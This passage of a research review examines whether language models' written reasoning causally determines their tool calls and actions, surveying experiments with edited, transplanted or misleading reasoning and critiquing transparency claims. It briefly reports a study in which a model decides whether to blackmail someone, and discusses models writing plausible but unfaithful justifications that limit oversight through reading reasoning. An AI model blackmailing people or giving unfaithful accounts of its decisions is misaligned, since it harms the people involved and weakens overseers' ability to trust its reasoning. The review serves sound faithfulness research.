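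Hu and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol judge samples of tool use on two of the benchmarks. The model trained on the selected examples used the output of its code correctly 71.3% and 84.2% of the time, compared with 41.9% and 58.5% for the model trained on the full set. Its first call was justified more often than the full-set model's on one benchmark but less often on the other, at 46.9% against 62.5%. Longer reasoning in the examples therefore didn't consistently improve the decision about whether to use a tool.

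The study can't show whether this reasoning made invented calls more or less common. Both tools were always available in the tests with tools, and the measure of tool use left out calls to tools that didn't exist.

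## Replacing the reasoning text to see whether the action changes

Researchers can keep the model and task fixed, change only the reasoning text, and check whether the action changes. This comes closer to isolating the text's effect than comparing differently trained models. The results vary a lot. Replacement arguments led one model to choose wrongly, even though its own reasoning didn't help it. A robot policy succeeded about as often with gibberish as with correct reasoning.

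Of the main experiments in this section, only the one on edited checklists and queries uses function calls. In the others, the model picks a household command, a move on a grid or a motor command, so their results apply to tool calls only by analogy.

### Usefulness and dependence

Reasoning effectiveness is how useful a model's reasoning is. Dependence is the share of cases in which changing the reasoning text changes the action, whether or not the new action is better.

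Suppose a model would make the right weather call for San Francisco without any reasoning, so its reasoning isn't useful in that case. If someone changed the city in the reasoning to San Diego, the model might still put San Diego in the call, which would show that the call depends strongly on the reasoning. A model might also gain a lot from its reasoning and yet not act on a wrong sentence that someone had inserted.

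Researchers change the text in four main ways:

| Change | What comes before the weather call | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | whether the model needs any text |
| Filler | meaningless text | whether the content matters |
| Wrong argument | reasoning that concludes "San Diego, CA" | whether the model follows an error |
| Transplant | reasoning about a request for Boston | whether the call follows the reasoning or the request |

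Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the reasoning's content. The other two changes let us predict a particular action. If the call contains the predicted "San Diego, CA", general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

### Following reasoning that doesn't help

In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose between two actions in a simulated household, one from an expert's run and the other from the untrained model. The reward depended on the choice and its format, not on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

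They then gave the original and trained models 400 new choices. To remove the reasoning, they closed the reasoning block before the model could write in it. To test the effect of a wrong argument, they filled the block with a plausible case for the worse action and let the model write only its choice.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
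| Correct without reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after a wrong rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Chose the action the wrong rationale favoured | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The original model got five more choices right without reasoning than with it, yet it made almost no correct choices when given a wrong rationale. After training, the model got 23 more choices right with its own reasoning than without it, and wrong rationales misled it much less.

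The original model was probably easier to mislead because it was weaker. Picking one of the two actions at random would be right about half the time, so a model that was right 45% of the time had little basis for rejecting a confident argument. The last two rows don't add up to 100% because, after the wrong rationale, the original model gave neither action in 16% of cases and the trained model in 21%. Part of the trained model's 30-point drop may therefore reflect unusable answers.

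The original model's reasoning did help it complete whole household tasks, where a prompt to think step by step raised its success rate from 32.62% to 50.00%. The same prompt didn't help on a shopping benchmark, where the success rate fell from 18.20% to 15.53%.

### Reasoning from a different decision

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moves around a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers took the prompt from one decision, added about the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, and made the model choose a move immediately. The experiment had 396 of these mismatched pairs and 396 controls in which the prompt and the reasoning agreed.

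At the 90% cut, the model's top choice matched the transplanted reasoning in 68.9% of mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of the controls. So the model usually followed the transplanted reasoning, but the grid in the prompt still had some influence. Across the three cuts, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the transplanted reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the original decision.

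The result for the shortest transplants is odd. In ordinary runs, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of its reasoning, yet a transplanted opening of that length was enough to bring the other decision's move to about 0.6. Part of this may be bias, since before any reasoning the model already tended to favour moving right. Reporting how often it chose the other decision's move without transplanted text would help separate this bias from the effect of the transplant.

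Okcu and colleagues also inserted a single passage saying that the grid had been rechecked and that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the move named in the passage. Even when that probability was 0.95 or higher, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. Activation steering near the end of the reasoning produced the intended move only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as steering in a random direction.

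In these tests, the model had to choose a move immediately after the inserted text, so it couldn't recheck the grid and correct an error. The inserted text also named the move, so the model could have just copied it. The experiment is good evidence that the latest text controls the immediate choice, but it doesn't show how often an error would persist if the model could keep reasoning.

### A robot policy that did as well with gibberish

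The model DeepThinkVLA controls a robot arm. In each cycle, it takes camera images and an instruction as input, writes some reasoning, and outputs ten steps of motor commands. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced this reasoning during 100 simulated episodes.

| Reasoning supplied | Task success | Gripper command differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
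| The policy's own | 86.0% | – |
| Correct | 89.0% | 19.1% |
| Stated action reversed | 91.0% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90.0% | 22.2% |
| None | 91.0% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, and 100 episodes are too few to rule out an effect of up to about ten points. Still, the robot succeeded no more often with correct reasoning than with gibberish, and changing "grasp" to "release" in the text didn't stop it from grasping things.

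The gripper commands changed in 18.6% to 26.7% of the edited steps across all conditions. These figures may overstate how much the commands depended on the reasoning text. Once the robot has moved differently, its camera records a different scene, so later commands could differ for that reason alone.

A larger test gave a similar result. The researchers used a second model to guide the policy's reasoning, which raised the accuracy of the policy's statements about what the gripper was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%. Over 1,509 episodes, task success fell slightly, from 78.86% to 78.26%. The corrected reasoning turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so it affected outcomes without making success more likely.

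Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found much stronger effects with the same policy. They swapped object names in its reasoning but left the instruction intact, and success fell by 20.8 points. In one run, the instruction was to turn on the stove, but the altered reasoning named a cream cheese box, and the robot picked up the box.

In the reverse test, they gave the policy a wrong instruction together with the reasoning it would have written for the right one. Success was 47.8 points higher than with the wrong instruction and the reasoning that followed from it, but still 38.0 points below normal. The substituted reasoning therefore recovered a little over half of the drop caused by the wrong instruction.

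Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the camera image can't show which one the user wants. In many other robot tasks, the image and the instruction already determine what to do, so the policy doesn't need the reasoning.

Something similar should hold for tool calls. The request and the function's schema are still in the context when the model writes its call, so it can often work out "San Francisco, CA" again without the reasoning. Deleting the reasoning should matter more when it contains the result of a long calculation.

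### Arguments that follow an edited checklist

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested real tool calls in *Breaking the Chain*. In one of their four tasks, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each checklist item true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. The researchers flipped an item and had the model continue from the edited checklist. In one case, the edit reduced the number of true items from seven to six, and the model correctly changed the grade from 7 to 6.

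In the tool version, the model calls a function named `calculate_score` with the list of true and false values as the argument, instead of counting the items itself. The researchers could then check whether the argument matched the edited list. The other tasks worked similarly, with a fact-checking list, a query about a table, or a record of the steps in a short program.

They measured how often a model's consistency broke down after an edit:

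> gap = (share of cases consistent before the edit) − (share consistent both before and after it)

Without a tool, the average gap was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks and smaller on the table task. With a tool, it was below three points for most combinations of model and task. The exceptions were mostly small models. On the chemistry task, the gap was 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B, and the smallest Llama model failed on the programming task.

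This is good evidence that most of these models can carry an edited list into a function's argument, but the task is close to copying because the prompt names the function, requires a call, and includes an instruction to match the argument to the text directly above it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether ordinary reasoning determines which function a model picks or how it converts a request into an argument.

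The gap can also be small for a bad reason. In the version without tools, Llama-3.2 3B had a gap of zero on the table task because its answers were not consistent with its queries in the first place. The size of the improvement is also sometimes uncertain, because the paper reports two different gaps for Qwen3-8B on fact-checking without a tool, 41 points and 63 points.

### When following the text is a fault

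Somov and colleagues treat a model as faithful if its answer follows the edited text, even when the edit is wrong. One of their example programs adds one to a number and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 8. Suppose someone edits the model's record of the steps, changing the intermediate value from 4 to 5. A model that follows the edited record answers 10 and counts as faithful. If it reads the code again and answers 8, it counts as unfaithful, even though 8 is what the program returns.

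The largest model tested, Qwen3-235B, did badly by this standard. Its answers on the programming task were consistent with its own record in 74% of cases, but consistent both before and after an edit in only 16%. The researchers think capable models work out the answer directly from the code. Making the model pass the record to a tool prevents this, so if the record is wrong, the tool's answer will be wrong too.

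Without tools, models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that fixed one. This is worrying for anyone hoping to correct an agent by editing its reasoning. But the researchers could only test corrections on cases where the model had already made a mistake, which were probably harder.

An error in the reasoning is also more likely to change the answer on harder tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The last figure is probably too high, because people who checked a random sample from that set found a rate of 24%,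 compared with 44% from automatic labelling. The difference was also large when the only errors were changed numbers, with 64.5% of errors on hard arithmetic carrying through to the answer.

These were not tool calls, but they suggest that tests on easy calls could make an agent look less vulnerable to bad text than it is. Jia and Mu point out that an agent's reasoning can include text it didn't write, such as a tool's output, a retrieved document or another agent's notes. When the action depends strongly on the reasoning, an error in that text carries into the next action.

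When a model doesn't follow an error in its reasoning text, it may have noticed and corrected the error, or it may not have been using the text at all, and these cases are hard to tell apart. Jia and Mu had a language model classify the continuations that reached the right answer. The share it classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded its instructions.

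### Text the model wouldn't have written

Edited reasoning can also be unlike anything the model would write, in which case the model's reaction may reveal little about how it treats its own reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone. They inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences usually had little effect on the blackmail rate, but sentences with the same meaning sampled from the model at the same point in its reasoning had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

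So an awkward edit can make a model look less dependent on its reasoning than it is, but it could also make the model look more dependent. For example, swapping object names in the robot's reasoning can produce an instruction to turn the knob on a cream cheese box. Some of the drop in success may then come from the nonsensical instruction rather than from the robot pursuing the wrong object.

Deletion has a different problem. If someone removes the sentence about the "City, State" format, the model may work out the format again two sentences later and make the right call, and the deleted sentence would then seem not to matter. To avoid this, Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning repeatedly until the idea stayed out of everything that followed. Statements of a plan were hard to remove, but removing them completely had a large effect on the decision.

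Editing a step instead of deleting it avoids this problem, but it may exaggerate how much the model relied on the step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B puzzles that required it to look up a chain of facts about made-up names, writing down each step. When they replaced one name in the text with another that led to a different, known answer, the model gave that answer 88.2% of the time. They then left the text alone and changed only the model's activations at that step, copying them from a run in which the model had written the other name. The model gave the other name's answer 76.9% of the time.

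In matched cases, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that 111 answers changed only when they edited the text and 14 changed only when they edited the activations. The difference between the two methods was largest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points for two-step puzzles compared with 6.6 for six-step puzzles. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relied on its written steps, and that scores from text editing are best treated as upper limits.

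The true overstatement may be smaller than the 11-point average difference, because some of that difference could come from activation edits that didn't fully work. The activation method changed the answer only 83% of the time even when it was applied to the original fact in the prompt, which the model needed to solve the puzzle.

The text-editing score directly measures how an agent responds to edited reasoning, so it is useful to someone who wants to correct the agent by rewriting its reasoning. It is weaker evidence of whether a reasoning step caused the original action, because the model may be reacting to a contradiction that the edit introduced.

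## What effectiveness scores say about transparency

Cheng and colleagues write of the Qwen2.5-3B model they rewarded only for correct calls that a low ACE score indicates too little support for the decision, and that the model's reasoning "lacks transparency" even when the call is right. But transparency is how far a reader can learn from the reasoning why the model made its call, and ACE measures only how much the reasoning helps the student model.

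There is a sensible argument for connecting effectiveness scores to transparency. If the student's success rate rises from 20% to 80%, the reasoning must have given it something relevant to the right call, such as which function to use or what form an argument takes. A person who reads the reasoning gets that information too. If the reasoning led the first model to its call, it should also lead another model there. Cheng and colleagues rely on this last step when they say that the score measures whether the reasoning can guide both the student and the model that wrote it, although they tested only the student.

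### Useful text and explanatory text

Three invented cases show how usefulness and transparency can separate.

| Reasoning prefix | Student without it | Student with it | Effectiveness | Shows why the model made its call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the finished call | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 | no |
| True account of an easy decision | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | yes |
| True account of a mistake | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | yes |

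Suppose a model's whole reasoning for the San Francisco request is "Call the weather function with San Francisco, CA." In this simple case of answer leakage, the student copies the call and always succeeds, so the prefix gets the highest possible score. The reader learns what the model is about to do, which the call would have shown anyway, but not whether the model added "CA" because of the schema, an example or habit.

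Now suppose the user asks about "Boston, MA" and only one function is available. The model writes that this function returns the weather and that the location is already in the right format. If this is exactly how it decided, the reasoning fully explains the decision to the reader. The score is still zero, because the student would have made the right call without it.

In the last case, the user mentions living in Maine and asks about the weather in Portland. The model writes that it will assume the largest city of that name, and it calls the function with "Portland, OR". This explanation would help anyone debugging the system, but it misleads the student and gets a negative score. This could matter for the R2IF results, because the correctness-only Qwen model got more than two thirds of the non-live cases wrong, and honest accounts of those mistakes would have lowered its ACE. But such accounts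 can't easily explain the gap between that model and the R2IF version, since they were almost equally accurate.

Cases like the easy decision also occur in real data. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 continuations from each point in a model's reasoning to measure how much each step changed the probability of the model's original answer. They point out that a step can be logically necessary and still score zero if the model would have reached the same answer from any point.

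In one test, Qwen3-1.7B answered moral questions that came with a hint about the answer. It gave the hinted answer 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the hint. With the hint, the share of responses with at least one step that clearly mattered fell from 58% to 15%. Once the hint had settled the answer, a sentence that openly mentioned the hint could add nothing to the answer's probability, even though it would be the most revealing sentence for a reader.

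### What can be inferred from a score

A large positive score shows that the prefix contained something the student could use, even if it was only a helpful layout. It doesn't show that the tested model used the same thing, or that a reader could tell why the model made the tool call.

We can infer very little about transparency from a score near zero, because the case may have been easy, the reasoning may have been empty, or the student may have failed to use it.

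Negative scores are more interesting when the tested model made the right call, because the text then pointed the student away from the call the model went on to make. A reader who trusted the text might also have expected a different call, so these cases are the best evidence available for Cheng and colleagues' claim. They would be worth separating out and reading, since the published averages mix them with cases where the text accurately reflected the model's mistake and cases where the student may have refused because of the format.

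Completely transparent reasoning doesn't necessarily have a positive score either, as the Boston and Portland cases show.

### Ratings from eight readers

Cheng and colleagues also had eight people each rate five tasks, with reasoning from four versions of Llama3.2-3B, on four scales. The table also lists each version's ACE and accuracy on BFCL.

| | Raw | Correctness-only | ToolRL | R2IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
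| Predictability | 2.825 | 2.450 | 2.875 | 4.850 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.150 | 2.725 | 3.300 | 4.825 |
| Interpretability | 2.875 | 2.575 | 2.900 | 4.800 |
| Faithfulness | 2.775 | 2.275 | 2.650 | 4.775 |
| ACE | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.18 | +0.05 |
| Accuracy | 37.59% | 64.26% | 66.26% | 72.21% |

The readers rated R2IF's reasoning higher than every other version's on all four scales, and the differences were statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues call this direct evidence that their method makes reasoning more interpretable.

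But the ratings and ACE match only on which version is best. Among the other three, the correctness-only model had the highest ACE and the lowest rating on every scale, and ranking the three by faithfulness exactly reverses their ACE order. The study therefore gives little reason to treat ACE and readers' opinions as substitutes for each other. It doesn't prove that they conflict, because the differences among these three versions are small and five tasks can't represent a whole benchmark.

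The study also left out the SFT model. Because R2IF starts with the same imitation of GPT-4o, the readers may have liked GPT-4o's style as much as anything the R2IF rewards added. The parameter-level reward probably also helped, since a model could earn it by writing a tidy justification of the right answer, even if it hadn't used that justification to find the answer.

### Why readers can't see the cause

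The four scales come from *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025). In its questionnaire, readers rate "faithfulness" by agreeing or disagreeing with two statements: that the reasoning has no major gaps or missing steps, and that it is consistent with the facts in the context. Neither statement concerns what caused the model's answer.

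Asking the reader directly whether the reasoning caused the call wouldn't help much. Suppose two models write the same reasoning and make the same weather call, but one relies on its reasoning to work out the state, while the other would have written "San Francisco, CA" whatever its reasoning contained. The reader sees identical text and has to give both the same rating. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that changes the text or the model's internal state. Models can also write plausible reasons for a call that researchers forced by steering.

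Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people identify causes within a model's reasoning in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and checked whether the model then wrote a different sentence at a later point. Eighty participants answered 50 questions each, choosing which of four earlier sentences had influenced the later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time.

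The test is somewhat harsh, because a reader could easily miss the influence of a sentence and still understand how the model solved the problem. In the paper's illustrated example, the influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and removing it changes how the model begins its next sentence. The problems were school mathematics, and the models always got them right. The result is stronger evidence that people can't identify which sentences influence later ones than that they misunderstand the solution.

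Language models that read the text aren't good at picking out the steps that matter either. Du and colleagues describe two nearly identical steps in one solution, both suggesting that the model may have made an error. One had no effect on the probability of the final answer, and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Of the several models they tested, the best one without special training scored about a ninth of the highest score the measurement noise allowed. Training helped a lot on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on correct ones. These results all come from mathematics, and reasoning before a tool call is usually shorter and may be easier to follow.

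### Reasoning that people like and reasoning that helps

Bhambri and colleagues tested whether reasoning has to be interpretable to improve a model's performance. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about which events in a person's life overlapped in time. The training examples contained one of four kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's original text, a summary of it, an explanation of it written afterwards, or a short correct derivation produced by an algorithm.

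Training on R1's original text gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The researchers then had a separate group of 25 people rate each kind of reasoning, and R1's text got the lowest ratings. It scored 3.33 and 3.34 out of 5 on the two faithfulness statements. The algorithm's derivations, which were among the worst training material, scored 4.72 and 4.84.

This is good evidence that readers' ratings don't predict how much a model learns from a piece of reasoning. It doesn't directly show whether the reasoning a model writes before an answer helps with that answer, because participants rated the training material, not the fine-tuned models' own text. R1's text is also long and wandering, and people rated reading it as far more mentally demanding (4.65) than reading the derivations (2.31). Reading effort is an obstacle to transparency, but it is separate from whether the text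 is true. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that accurate or faithful reasoning can still make an error hard for a user to find.

The R2IF ratings only partly fit this pattern. Correctness-only training made the Llama model almost 27 points more accurate but lowered its rating on every scale, while R2IF raised both accuracy and ratings.

### Transparency claims in other tool-calling papers

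Other papers infer transparency from higher accuracy, or simply from the fact that the model wrote some reasoning.

*Think-Augmented Function Calling* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a "think" parameter to each function. The model fills it with reasoning, sometimes with a separate note for a complicated argument, and the software removes this text before running the function. The method raised the average pass rate on ToolBench, a large set of tasks with real web services, by 1.7 to 2.5 points for each of seven models. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the resulting arguments in 69.6% of comparisons and those from standard function calling in 18.2%.

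Wei and colleagues present the method as a way to make function calling more transparent. They describe how the model generates a call with this equation, simplified here:

> P(reasoning, arguments | request) = P(reasoning | request) × P(arguments | request, reasoning)

They write that this ensures that the reasoning comes before the argument values and informs them. But the equation is the general rule for the probability of two things occurring together. It also holds for a model that ignores its reasoning, in which case the last term equals P(arguments | request). Finding out whether the arguments depend on the reasoning requires a test, such as filling the "think" parameter with reasoning from another request.

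Their accuracy comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. Both versions ran inside ReAct, a framework in which the model already writes reasoning between its actions. The researchers also refined the new parameter's wording using feedback from validation tasks. The gain therefore comes from additional reasoning combined with tuned instructions.

In *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates*, Dang, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the model follow a fixed sequence of steps, from identifying the functions to checking the drafted call. On version 2 of BFCL, Qwen2.5-14B scored 73.28 with this template, 77.33 without reasoning and 62.25 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On Nexus, another benchmark, the template was about two points better than no reasoning. The researchers conclude that the template "preserves interpretability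 through intermediate reasoning". They didn't test interpretability in this comparison, and they seem to base the conclusion only on the steps being visible.

They also found that the template raised GPT-4o's score from 74.79 to 80.26 when the model used its built-in function-calling interface, even though it wrote no intermediate steps there. When it did write out its reasoning, the template raised the score by only 2.3 points. At least for GPT-4o, much of the template's benefit doesn't require readable reasoning.

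Dang and colleagues also built a training set of 10,830 examples. A language model wrote the reasoning for each one after seeing the correct call, so each text justifies a known answer. The researchers kept an example if a model could use the reasoning to produce the correct call, or another call that a judge accepted. This filter resembles R2IF's test without the baseline, and reasoning that only stated the call would pass it. A model trained on these examples may well use its own reasoning when it makes a call, but the filter can't establish that.

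Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action in Arabic*, fine-tuned a very small model (270 million parameters) to make tool calls from requests in Arabic. On 240 test cases, an exploratory version trained to reason first wrote reasoning before every call, named the right function 99.2% of the time, and got a perfect score for its arguments. The researchers call the reasoning an "explicit decision trace".

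The 100% figure shows that the model followed the format, which it learned in training and the software enforced during the test. The 99.2% figure means the model named the right function in about 238 of 240 cases, but there is no score for the same model on the same cases without reasoning. The main version, which doesn't reason, named the right function 62% to 76% of the time, depending on the dialect, on a much larger test. The reasoning version also had extra training on 12,000 examples, with more cases where it should call nothing. These results therefore don't show whether reasoning improved the tool calls, and measuring transparency would need a further test.

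### Predicting what the model will do

If a reader has really learned why a model made a decision, they should be better at predicting what it will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted its decision about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score has the same with-minus-without form as ACE, but it is a share of the possible improvement:

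> normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, going from 80% to 85% is a normalised gain of 25%. As in the test by Hase and colleagues, the predictors must match the tested model's actual decision, right or wrong. The Portland reasoning could therefore score well by helping a reader predict the model's choice for other cities that share a name.

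The explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. They also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had made the same decision. So they contained some information about the particular model and not just the task. Mayne and colleagues mostly tested explanations written for users, but reached the same conclusion with chain-of-thought reasoning.

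In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation misled all five predictors about the next decision. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

This is a better test of transparency than ACE, but it doesn't show that the explanation caused the decision. The researchers randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation given after the answer can't have caused that answer, although it can still describe what the model responds to.

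The results may not extend to less structured tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models didn't help any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

Human readers may also benefit less than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. When participants saw GPT-4's reasoning or explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. This is a good reason to be cautious about R2IF's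 interpretability ratings, since people can feel they understand a model much better without predicting its answers much better.

Researchers can also train directly for predictability, using the method from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. This training improved detection of the influence of hints in the question by about 35 points, but it improved prediction by only two points when the question was changed in more general ways.

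The same kind of test would be easy to set up for tool calls. Researchers could show people a user's request about San Francisco with the model's reasoning and tool call, then ask them to predict what the model would do if the user had written only "Portland". A control group would see the same request and call without the reasoning. If the people who saw the reasoning were better at predicting whether the model would choose Oregon, choose Maine or ask the user, the reasoning would have given them some information about how the model decides.
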